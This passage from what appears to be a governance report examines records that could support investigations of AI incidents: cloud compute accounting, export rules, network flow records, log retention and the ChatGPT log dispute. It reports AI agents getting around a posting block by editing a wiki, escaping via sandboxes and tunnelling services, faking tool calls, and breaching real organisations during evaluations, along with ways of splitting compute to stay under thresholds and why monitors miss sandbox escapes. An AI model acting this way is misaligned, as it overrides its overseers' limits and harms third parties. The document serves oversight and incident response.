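There is some evidence that this can work. Researchers trained classifiers on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, and the best classifier distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to a commercial cloud. In such studies, researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Even with 95 percent accuracy, a provider that classified 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong, and some of those mistakes could lead a regulator to investigate an innocent customer.

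The signs of a large training run have also changed since 2024, when Heim and colleagues expected one to keep its chips fairly constantly busy and exchange little data with the outside world. That describes a model learning from a fixed collection of text. Developers now also train agents by having them attempt tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the model. In the system that *Let It Flow* describes, demand for chips peaks when a new batch of attempts begins and falls while a few slow attempts finish. Chips also switch between running the agent and updating it. A classifier built on the 2024 description might label this pattern as a business serving customers rather than a laboratory training a model.

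### Counting the computing

Heim and colleagues call the remaining task *compute accounting*: estimating how many calculations a customer's machines performed. The simplest estimate needs little more than the bill:

**operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's software achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

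The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set its reporting threshold for training at 10^26 operations, so this customer would have used about a tenth of the threshold. The customer's total covers all its computing in those 30 days, so it can't be used to determine whether the customer trained one large model, trained a dozen small ones or ran a service answering questions from the public.

The provider knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the time, but often has to assume the utilisation. In the example, 20 percent would give 5.2 × 10^24 operations and 60 percent would give 1.56 × 10^25, with no change to the bill. If a law required reports at 10^25 operations, the customer would have to report at 39 percent utilisation but not at 38. The provider can be sure only that the total did not exceed 2.6 × 10^25, which assumes that every chip ran at full speed throughout.

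A provider can narrow the range by taking measurements. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and the flow of data to and from a chip's memory also indicates how much work it has done. Reading these may require access to the machine that the provider doesn't have. Power consumption is easier to observe from outside, but it isn't proportional to the work done. Agent training makes the work harder to estimate, because chips do little while waiting for the last few attempts to finish, but that time still counts as rented.

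A customer can also divide the work among providers. If it runs 5,000 chips with each of two providers for the 30 days, each provider counts only 5.2 × 10^24 operations. If it instead uses 10,000 chips for ten days with each of three providers in turn, each counts about 3.5 × 10^24. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. When the customer uses three providers in turn, each would still see machines working at the full rate of 4 × 10^18 operations per second and could recognise part of a larger job. When it uses two providers at once, each sees half the rate as well as half the total.

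Heim and colleagues think the market limits developers' ability to stay under the threshold by splitting training across providers. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much training computation as the last. If the threshold is set just above the computation used for current models, a developer hiding the next generation would have to spread the work over more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to take a share.

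Later developments weaken this argument. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that capability now depends less on the computation used in training. Developers can improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem or by giving it better tools. *Position* cites a small, openly available model, Qwen3-4B, which matched much larger reasoning models after researchers changed how it combined its attempts at an answer. Someone with such a model might never come near a training threshold.

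Some laboratories, such as Google's, have no separate cloud provider, and others have close financial ties to the cloud companies that serve them. Heim and colleagues warn that laboratories and providers with such ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a registry of who has bought advanced chips. Without such checks, a government that uses a provider's records to confirm a laboratory's account is relying on the same company or its business partner.

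In an emergency, compute accounting would mostly help officials judge the scale of the problem. It could show whether a suspicious account was using eight chips or eight thousand, and whether the number was growing. That would help them decide how urgent it is, even when the total is far below any legal threshold.

### Who is renting the machines

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. According to Lu, each report would have included the customer's name and address, source of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses. The rule would have carried out parts of President Biden's order on AI and an earlier order from Donald Trump's first term.

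Civil-liberties groups objected. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argued in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand proof from Americans as well to find out which customers were foreign. Providers would also have had to keep the internet address and time of every foreign customer's visit for long periods. CDT thought the reports would breach the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits what providers may disclose without legal process, and that the record keeping might conflict with European data-protection law.

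CDT's complaint about retention is valid, but an investigator would need those addresses and times to trace an account after an incident. Heim and colleagues avoided most of this conflict by proposing identity checks only for customers renting at frontier scale. They noted that critics had called the broader checks ineffective against cyber threats. The narrower scheme would protect more people's privacy, but it would miss a harmful agent running on a few rented machines.

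President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. That did not necessarily end the proposal, which was also based on the order from Trump's first term, and Lu still described it as a draft rule in autumn 2025. Its status since then is unclear.

The Commerce Department has meanwhile tightened export controls. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, those companies appeared free to rent time on the same chips in other countries. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a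 company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

Under the usual definition in US export rules, this measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. If the chip in the worked example reaches its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, it scores 16,000, and 750 such chips reach the limit. The limit applies to the capacity available to a customer, whether or not the customer uses it, so a provider can check whether a customer has reached it from the hardware it has rented out.

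The rule also tries to deal with customers who split their computing between sites. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the rule adds up computing power across linked data centres. Katten describes these as sites that share resources, balance work between them or copy data as a single whole. A customer who rented separately from two unconnected providers might still stay under the limit with each.

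To comply with the rule, companies have to learn more about who uses their machines. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre withholds the information, Katten says, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data-centre operators may need to find out who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the capacity. Existing contracts may not entitle operators to ask for this information.

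The rule is in force but could still change, as Commerce is taking comments until 18 January 2027. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. There are also doubts about the rule's legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce used to advise that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

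For incident response, the new rule is a partial substitute for the 2024 proposal. It should produce better records of which companies are behind large rentals. But it concerns where a company has its headquarters and who owns it, and it does not cover small accounts. If a model escaped onto a few machines paid for with a stolen card, the rule would probably have produced no useful record.

### How much of this is feasible

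In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI concluded that the commercial, technical and legal feasibility of overseeing AI at the cloud level "has yet to be investigated in depth". Two years earlier, Heim and colleagues, several of them also from the Centre, were more confident. They called record keeping "highly feasible" and considered several kinds of verification likely to be feasible.

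The 2026 paper asks providers to do something harder, which explains part of the difference. Heim and colleagues wanted to detect very large training runs, which few customers can afford and are difficult to hide. Goemans and colleagues focus on the misuse of finished models, which takes far less computing and looks more like ordinary business.

Goemans and colleagues consider whether a provider could find such misuse by scanning the content of requests automatically and keeping logs only when a highly accurate filter detected something like work on a dangerous pathogen. This might work where the provider hosts the model. Customers who rent hardware and run their own models would be much harder to cover, and Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be lawful or commercially viable.

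The provider could instead watch for unusual surges in computing. This should work for tasks where more computing brings much better results, such as searching software for security flaws. But legitimate customers also use a lot of computing, and Goemans and colleagues aren't sure that misuse would stand out.

They think the methods would work better together. If a content filter warning coincided with a surge in computing use, that might justify looking at a few specific logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. This would reduce false alarms, but it depends on the provider verifying customers properly. An attacker who had taken over a security company's account could search for software flaws and appear to be doing the company's normal work.

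The doubts in *Position* apply much less to records that providers already keep. Heim and colleagues note that providers already hand over customer information in response to enforceable government requests. An official who has a machine's internet address and the time of an attack can ask which account was using it, and the provider can answer without a new classifier. It is much harder for a provider to determine whether a dangerous model is running anywhere in its data centres. Heim and colleagues support the methods this would require with interviews and laboratory results, while Goemans and colleagues give reasons why the methods might fail. Neither paper reports a trial in which a commercial provider searched its data centres for such a model and found it.

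## Records held by telecommunications and internet network operators

A cloud provider may know that a machine is sending data even if it can't tell what the machine is running. To find out where the data went and who received it, an investigator may need records from the network operators that carried it. These operators see traffic from agents that no laboratory monitors, but they record much less about each event than a laboratory does.

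### What each operator records

An internet provider gives each customer an IP address, the number other computers use to send data to that customer, and logs which account had which address and when. These logs, together with names and billing details, make up the provider's subscriber records. An investigator who finds an IP address in a victim's log can use these records to link it to a person or business. The investigator also needs the exact time, because the provider may give the same address to another customer the next day.

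The provider's routers also produce flow records. The routers of the larger carriers that connect providers do too, but those carriers don't know who the customers at either end are.

Before a computer contacts a service by name, it looks up the service's IP address through a domain-name resolver. The resolver's operator can log the name, the time and the IP address the request came from. Many people use their internet provider's resolver, but companies such as Google and Cloudflare also run public ones. Security firms compile histories of which names pointed to which addresses. These histories help trace an attacker's servers, though they usually leave out who looked the names up.

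Networks also announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can deliver data to, and public archives keep those announcements. An investigator can use this routing data to find the network responsible for an address on a given day, but it contains nothing about individual connections.

Many AI services use a content-delivery network, a company whose computers, usually located near the user, receive requests on the service's behalf. The company normally decrypts each request to filter it and pass it on. It can therefore log which function of the service someone used, and could technically read the content, which an ordinary carrier cannot do.

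### One request to an inference provider

Suppose an agent on a laptop in a small firm's office asks a model hosted by an inference provider what to do next.

The laptop first looks up the inference provider's name. The resolver's operator can record that name and the office's address, but it does not receive the request that follows. The laptop saves the answer for a while, so a hundred requests in quick succession may produce a single lookup. Canale and Soulis (2026) found in *Detecting Shadow AI* that saved answers lasted one to five minutes in their tests.

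The laptop then opens an encrypted connection. The office router replaces the laptop's internal address with the office's public one, so the internet provider can link the connection to the firm's account but not to a particular laptop. The router may have a record of which laptop it was. Only the laptop can show which program made the request. The internet provider can also record the destination, the time and the amount of data. In many cases it can see the name of the service, because computers often send that name unencrypted when they open a connection.

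A larger carrier may take the data over the next part of its route. That carrier sees the same two addresses but has no subscriber record for the office.

If the inference provider uses a content-delivery network, the laptop's connection ends at that network. The carriers' flow records then contain a destination address that many unrelated websites may share. The content-delivery network decrypts the request and sends it over a second connection to the inference provider, which can record the prompt and the customer's account.

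Some destinations are easier to identify. Anthropic publishes the address ranges reserved for access to its models, so Canale and Soulis could identify connections to them without a lookup record. A flow record with such an address is good evidence that the office contacted Anthropic's service, though not that an agent made the request.

The model's reply may tell the agent to use a tool, and what the network operators see next depends on where that tool runs. Li, Gao and colleagues (*ANT*, 2026) recorded the traffic of working agents. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched the web, the model's host carried out the search, so most of the traffic near the agent was still between the agent and the host. When Claude Code fetched a specific page, it connected to the website itself, which produced a new domain lookup and a download.

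The network-equipment maker Cisco ran a similar test for its *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026). Cisco's agent used 44 sources to research a company and reached all of them through a web proxy, a server that fetches pages on a user's behalf. An internet provider near the agent would have seen connections to OpenAI and the proxy, but not to the 44 sources.

### What the operators miss

The most common type of IP address is scarce, so many mobile and home internet providers put large numbers of customers behind a single address. They tell the customers apart by port number, a label attached to each connection. To identify one customer, the provider needs the address, the port and a precise time. Web servers often log the address and time but not the port. Without the port, the provider may be able only to list everyone who was using the address at that moment.

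Some traffic never crosses a public carrier's network. Large technology companies move data between their data centres over fibre they own or lease. A carrier that leases out bare fibre does not run the equipment at either end, so it has no flow records for that traffic. If a model copied itself between two data centres belonging to the same company, the largest transfer in the incident might appear only in that company's records.

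A relay passes on traffic under its own address. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took over a sandbox hosted by another company, Modal, and used it as a base, according to Hugging Face's account, which the software developer Willison quotes on his blog. Flow records from Hugging Face's side would probably have led investigators to Modal, and they would then have needed Modal's records to trace the attack further. Some commercial relays also resell access to AI models under their own domain names, so a connection to one may not look like AI traffic.

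Agents can set up their own relays. OpenAI reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents registered accounts with outside domain-name companies and with tunnelling companies, whose services make a computer on a closed network reachable from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol used a tunnelling service to expose a server running inside its test environment. An investigator might therefore have to ask for records from a small software company that few people would think of as a carrier.

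Computers can also encrypt their domain lookups and send them to a public resolver. The internet provider then sees a connection to the resolver but not the name being looked up. The resolver's operator still has the name if it keeps logs. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, also hides the service's name when the connection opens. Canale and Soulis point out that this does not fully protect the service's identity if the lookup or a distinctive address remains visible. But when the lookup is encrypted and the address belongs to a content-delivery network, the internet provider may know only that somebody in the office exchanged a certain amount of data with that network.

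Cisco found that about half of the connections to AI models at two service providers used QUIC, a newer way of sending data that encrypts more of the connection's technical details. Cisco expects this to make AI traffic harder for inspection equipment to recognise. An agent that runs its own model makes no connections to an outside model.

### How sampling loses connections

Computers split the data they send into packets. A busy router handles so many packets that carriers often examine only one in every N and build their flow records from that sample. A connection appears in the records only if the router samples at least one of its packets.

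The chance that the router skips any one packet is 1 − 1/N. If it picks packets independently, the chance that it skips all n packets in a connection is (1 − 1/N)^n. The chance that the connection is seen at all is therefore:

**1 − (1 − 1/N)^n**

If an operator randomly samples one packet in 1,000, a connection of 100 packets has about a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in its records, and one of 5,000 packets has about a 99.3 percent chance. A connection needs 693 packets to have an even chance.

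A single request to a model may be well below that. In Cisco's measurements, the median connection to an AI model lasted 1.3 seconds and the median rate was 338 kilobits per second. Multiplying the two gives about 55 kilobytes, or 36 packets of the usual maximum size, which would have a 3.5 percent chance of appearing. This estimate is rough because the product of two medians is not the median size, and models that stream their answers word by word may send more, smaller packets. But if an agent made 100 connections of 36 packets each, the chance that at least one would appear is about 97 percent. The carrier could probably confirm that the machine had been contacting the provider, but not that it had made a particular request at the moment of an attack.

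Sampling also affects estimates of how much data moved, because the carrier multiplies the number of packets it sampled by N. If N is 1,000, the carrier would sample an average of five packets from a connection of 5,000. Three or seven would not be unusual, and the estimate would then be 3,000 or 7,000. The error almost disappears for a large transfer such as a 500-gigabyte model, which fills about 333 million packets, because the carrier would sample about 333,000 of them. Flow records are therefore much better at revealing the theft of a model than at revealing a short command sent to one.

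A missing record is weak evidence that a short connection never took place, because a 100-packet connection would go unrecorded about nine times out of ten. If a 5,000-packet connection is missing, it probably did not cross that router, though it may have taken another route.

### Which questions the records can answer

| Question | What network records can contribute |
|---|---|
| Did two systems communicate? | Often a clear yes, unless a relay or shared address hides one of them |
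| When? | A good estimate, but a single sampled packet does not give the start or end |
| How much data moved? | A close estimate for large transfers and a poor one for small ones |
| Which customer was it? | A name or business, if the subscriber records and port number are available |
| What did the messages contain? | Very little if they were encrypted |
| Was the software an AI agent? | A hint at most |
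| What was it trying to do? | Sometimes a hint, such as repeated attempts to connect to many machines |

An encrypted connection to an AI service could come from an agent, a person using a chatbot or an ordinary program that summarises documents. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They tested two detection rules that relied only on the behaviour of programs and their connections, and both flagged every twin as an agent. The rules ran on the computer itself and had data on which program made each connection, so they had more information than a carrier has.

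The size and timing of packets still give some clues about encrypted traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a method an internet provider could use to identify which agent service a customer is using from their encrypted traffic. Canale and Soulis give its F1 score as 0.866, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false identifications. They also cite a study that used the length of each piece of streamed text to reconstruct 27 percent of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 percent.

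*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends the idea to groups of agents working together. Its observer tries to infer their shared task from their encrypted traffic with the models, without seeing the messages the agents send one another. All these methods need a recording of individual packets. Ordinary flow records don't preserve that detail, so an operator would have to be recording packets before the incident.

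Misuse is hard to recognise even with full recordings. Li and colleagues tested 13 methods on 209 agent sessions, of which 20 were malicious. All 13 had an accuracy of at least 90 percent, but labelling every session harmless would score 90.4 percent. Seven caught fewer than half of the malicious sessions.

The results depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the sessions in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Attacking a website involves scanning it and sending it unusual requests, which changes the traffic, but writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing harmless code.

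One of the better methods caught 17 of the 20 malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. If a carrier applied it to a million agent sessions, of which 100 were malicious, and the same rates held, it would catch 85 of the malicious sessions and raise about 10,600 false alarms. It could still help investigators sort through the traffic of a few machines they already suspected.

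### What the Senate heard in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and telecommunications. Most of the testimony covered AI companies' need for networks or the risk that attackers might break into them. Much less of it covered networks as a source of evidence.

Jonathan Spalter testified to senators for USTelecom, the trade association of American broadband companies (*Written Testimony of Jonathan Spalter*, 2026). He mainly asked for faster permits to lay fibre, but he also said that agents make traffic "bursty", because an agent can send dozens of requests in a second and then go quiet. Cisco's measurements suggest that data flows more smoothly within each connection to a model than in ordinary web traffic. Both can be right, since Spalter was describing the gaps between requests and Cisco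 measured the flow during them. Neither pattern would identify an agent by itself, because plenty of ordinary automated software also sends requests in bursts.

In *Statement of Bob Everson*, Everson (2026) made the bolder claim, on Cisco's behalf, that its tools analyse traffic in real time to distinguish legitimate AI activity from "malicious anomalies". Cisco sells these tools, and the statement gives no error rates. The results from Li and colleagues are a reason to ask for those rates before relying on such a system in an emergency.

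Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, focused on the carriers' own security. Starting in 2021, a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight American carriers and reached the systems the carriers use for lawful wiretaps. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US carriers, responded in January 2025 by requiring them to secure their networks. It withdrew the requirement that November and relied on voluntary commitments instead. Ramzanali wants Congress to make carriers strengthen their defences and to require government testing of AI models before release.

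Ramzanali's concern also applies to evidence, although he does not make this argument. An intruder inside a carrier's systems might learn which customers investigators are watching, and would have more to steal if carriers collected more data on AI traffic.

Governments have discussed AI with carriers elsewhere, but mostly the carriers' own use of it. In the Global Coalition on Telecommunications' *Principles on Artificial Intelligence adoption in the telecommunications industry*, Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States encourage operators to share information about security incidents in their AI systems. The principles do not cover handing over flow records when someone else's AI system causes harm. Bollinger and colleagues' proposal to monitor traffic to inference providers comes closer to that.

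### Whether investigators have used carrier records

Investigators do not appear to have relied on a carrier's records in any documented AI incident. The case for using them rests on cybersecurity, where investigators routinely use flow records to find which other machines an intruder contacted, and subscriber records to find who was assigned an IP address. There is no obvious reason these methods would fail when the intruder is an AI agent, though the subscriber might be another victim.

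An incident on a German wiki in June 2026 shows how far an investigation can get with a victim's own logs. OpenAI had tried to stop its agents from posting on the web by blocking the type of request that websites normally use for posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*, the agents found a wiki that accepted changes through the type of request browsers use to read a page. A moderator restored the front page nine times. Addresses linked to OpenAI appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June, and the agents' activity stopped the next day. No automated system had detected the incident, and four researchers found it later by working out what kind of website an agent in that position would look for.

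If the wiki's connections were encrypted, a carrier could not have told whether the agents were reading pages or changing them. It could at most have confirmed that OpenAI's addresses had contacted the wiki, and when. This could still have been useful because, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, OpenAI did not acknowledge the incident until Reuters had written about it.

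## How long records last and how far they can be trusted

Outsiders could link OpenAI to the edits on the German wiki because the wiki had kept its logs. Many of a laboratory's own records disappear within weeks, sometimes before anyone knows there has been an incident. Those that survive may be altered, incomplete or wrong.

### Why records disappear

Most deletion is routine. Storage costs money, customers don't want companies to keep their conversations for years, and privacy laws in many countries let people demand deletion. A company therefore sets a retention period, after which its systems delete records automatically.

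OpenAI's retention periods depend on the service. The table gives the terms in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), last updated in October 2025. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

| Service | What happens to prompts and answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days | The user |
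| ChatGPT Team | OpenAI erases deleted and unsaved chats within 30 days | The user |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer sets the period, and OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days | The customer's administrators |
| API | OpenAI removes them from its logs after 30 days | OpenAI |
| API with Zero Data Retention | OpenAI never logs them | The customer, by agreement with OpenAI |

In most of these cases the customer decides which records survive, and in an investigation the customer may be the suspect. If someone misuses ChatGPT and then deletes the chat, investigators have at most 30 days to request it. The API terms matter most for agents, because developers usually connect their agents to a model through the API. Under those terms, OpenAI deletes the prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days, even if nobody has tried to hide anything.

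Under a Zero Data Retention agreement, OpenAI does not keep a business's prompts or the model's responses. A business might have good reasons to want one, such as handling medical or legal files. But if the business's agent caused harm, OpenAI could probably supply only account and billing details, and investigators would have to get the agent's instructions from the business.

OpenAI keeps records longer when it has to for legal reasons and, for consumer chats, for security reasons too. A laboratory that notices an incident in time can therefore keep the relevant records from being deleted. Anthropic required records for Fable 5 to be kept for at least 30 days, whereas OpenAI normally deletes API customers' records within 30 days. Neither policy would help much with an incident discovered six weeks after it happened.

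Cost affects how easily a company can search its records. According to a court filing by news organisations suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the company keeps ChatGPT conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. OpenAI has to retrieve and unpack compressed conversations before anyone can search them. The first month is therefore the best time to request almost any conversation, even one the user has not deleted.

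A laboratory can create a temporary machine for each run of an agent and delete it afterwards so that the next run starts clean. The agent's files and the machine's logs are then lost unless someone has copied them elsewhere. The transcript usually survives because the laboratory stores it separately, but it contains only what passed between the model and its tools. If the agent started a program that kept running in the background, the evidence of what that program did may have existed only on the deleted machine.

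Cen and colleagues point out that a developer may also update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version responsible for the behaviour. Investigators would then have the transcript but could not rerun the version that produced it.

Businesses that use AI agents, and the victims of those agents, also have gaps in their records. Robinson (2026), who writes about electronic evidence, warns that the fullest record of an incident involving an agent may be in telemetry that an organisation doesn't routinely keep or monitor. He advises organisations to set retention periods and decide who is responsible for preserving agent logs before a regulator or opposing lawyer asks for them.

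### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A preservation demand is a legal instruction to keep records, but it does not by itself give access to them. The *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft is a well-documented example of how hard both preservation and access can be. The case is not about an AI incident, but the records are the kind an incident investigator would want.

The *Times* and other news organisations say that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they want users' conversations as proof. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused, but asked why OpenAI could not set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws gave them the right to ask.

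By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. The news organisations had also given Wang figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of conversations. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

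The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, the Team version and the ordinary API, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. It could not affect customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had no records of theirs to preserve. OpenAI called the order an overreach that broke its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, declined to overrule Wang, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

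OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The two sides agreed the terms, and a judge approved them on 9 October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A chat deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore still exist or not depending on where the user was at the time. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites that the news organisations had named.

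OpenAI says the preserved data runs from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it. The 30-day period presumably explains the April start, since chats that users deleted in mid-April would still have existed on 13 May. The order kept the records from being deleted but gave the news organisations none of them, and when it ended, OpenAI said it was not handing the data to the *Times*, the court or anyone else.

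The parties also fought over which conversations OpenAI would hand over. The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, which the news organisations accepted as a first step. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business, so the sample was at most about 0.2 percent of the total.

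OpenAI then argued that it should search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang instead ordered it to produce all 20 million by 14 November 2025, or within a week of removing details that could identify users. In a memorandum that December, OpenAI (2025) objected that this disclosure was disproportionate to the needs of the case, and that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere but then minimised them. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, finding that she had weighed privacy sufficiently against the logs' relevance (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

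In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, again after removing identifying details. The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), brought the total to 108 million logs. The logs in these two collections date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

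The privacy objection is serious because some users had deleted their chats expecting them to be gone within a month, and removing names gives only limited protection. But removing too much can make the records useless. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the sample it handed over in December, about 950 per conversation on average. News Plaintiffs quote Wang calling the result "unusable".

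An incident investigator can usually avoid part of this problem by asking for a particular account or a few hours of activity instead of a sample of everyone's chats. A narrow request should also be quicker to fulfil. An OpenAI employee estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, a figure the news organisations dispute.

### What a custodian says it can't do

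In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats and nearly all of its API logs after the *Times* sued, compressed tens of billions of other chats so that nobody could search them, and kept deleting data after Wang's order. They also say that more than a million of the conversations chosen for the 20 million sample were gone before OpenAI produced it.

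The news organisations accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. OpenAI had said it had no tool for finding particular content in its logs. They say an employee contradicted this under oath in April 2026, after at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. In an emergency, a laboratory could give an official the same answer, and the official would have no quick way to check it.

These are allegations by one side. An OpenAI spokesperson called them "blatantly false" and accused the *Times* of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). OpenAI denied both violating the preservation order and misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). It also cited the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news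 outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have followed. In November 2026, Stein was about to consider whether he could decide the main copyright question without a trial (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

Robinson explains that in the United States, a duty to preserve records can arise once an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the federal court rules, a judge can act if the organisation then fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and loses them permanently. The judge must generally find that the loss harmed the other side, and can impose the heaviest penalties only if the organisation intended to deprive that side of the evidence. A laboratory that deletes its logs on schedule before anyone suspects an incident has therefore probably done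 nothing wrong under this rule. Governments also have statutory powers to order preservation, but these can save only records that still exist.

### Breaches that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's records had survived for months, but nobody had searched them for incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified three incidents by 24 July, notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

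The earliest breach dated to April. By the time Anthropic published, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

PyPI's automated security removed the malicious package about an hour after Mythos 5 uploaded it. That limited the damage, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own transcripts and later had to tell the PyPI team what had happened.

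Six of the 141,006 runs in the review had reached the three organisations. Anthropic could find them because, as it mentions in a footnote, it generally stores the transcripts of its benchmark tests. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, those from April would have been gone by the end of May, nearly two months before the review began, and the organisations might never have learned of the breaches. Finding the fourth incident, from January, would have required keeping transcripts for at least six months.

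Laboratories have good reason to keep transcripts of internal tests much longer than customers' chats. These transcripts contain few conversations with members of the public, so the main privacy objection in the ChatGPT dispute is much weaker here. Privacy is still a concern, because a transcript of a successful break-in may include the victim's passwords and data, which the laboratory has to protect for as long as it keeps the transcript.

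Anthropic found the three incidents within a day of starting to look, so longer retention would not have sped up the discovery. It acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Authenticity, completeness and truth

A record is authentic if it comes from the source that the custodian claims and nobody has altered it since. A set of records is complete if nothing relevant is missing. A record is true if events happened as it describes. Records can meet one of these standards and fail another, though people often treat the three as one when they call evidence "reliable".

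Anthropic's transcripts seem to be authentic, but they contain false statements, so confirming that nobody had edited them would not show that they were accurate. One false statement is in the prompts, which said that Claude had no internet access. Mythos 5 then mistook the year 2026 on the computers' clocks for proof that someone had staged the environment. Agents can also write false entries deliberately, as OpenAI's did when they faked tool calls.

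The ChatGPT dispute centres on whether the sample of conversations is complete. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the conversations in the sample, some because it had deleted the originals and some because of a processing error. The replacements could have lowered the share of conversations that used news articles by at most about ten percentage points, which would happen if every missing conversation had used them and none of the replacements did.

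Nobody can set a similar limit for the chats that OpenAI deleted before anyone chose the sample, because their contents are unknown. They may also differ from the chats that survived. This would matter a great deal in an investigation of misuse, since an offender has more reason than most users to delete a conversation.

### How a tamper-evident log works

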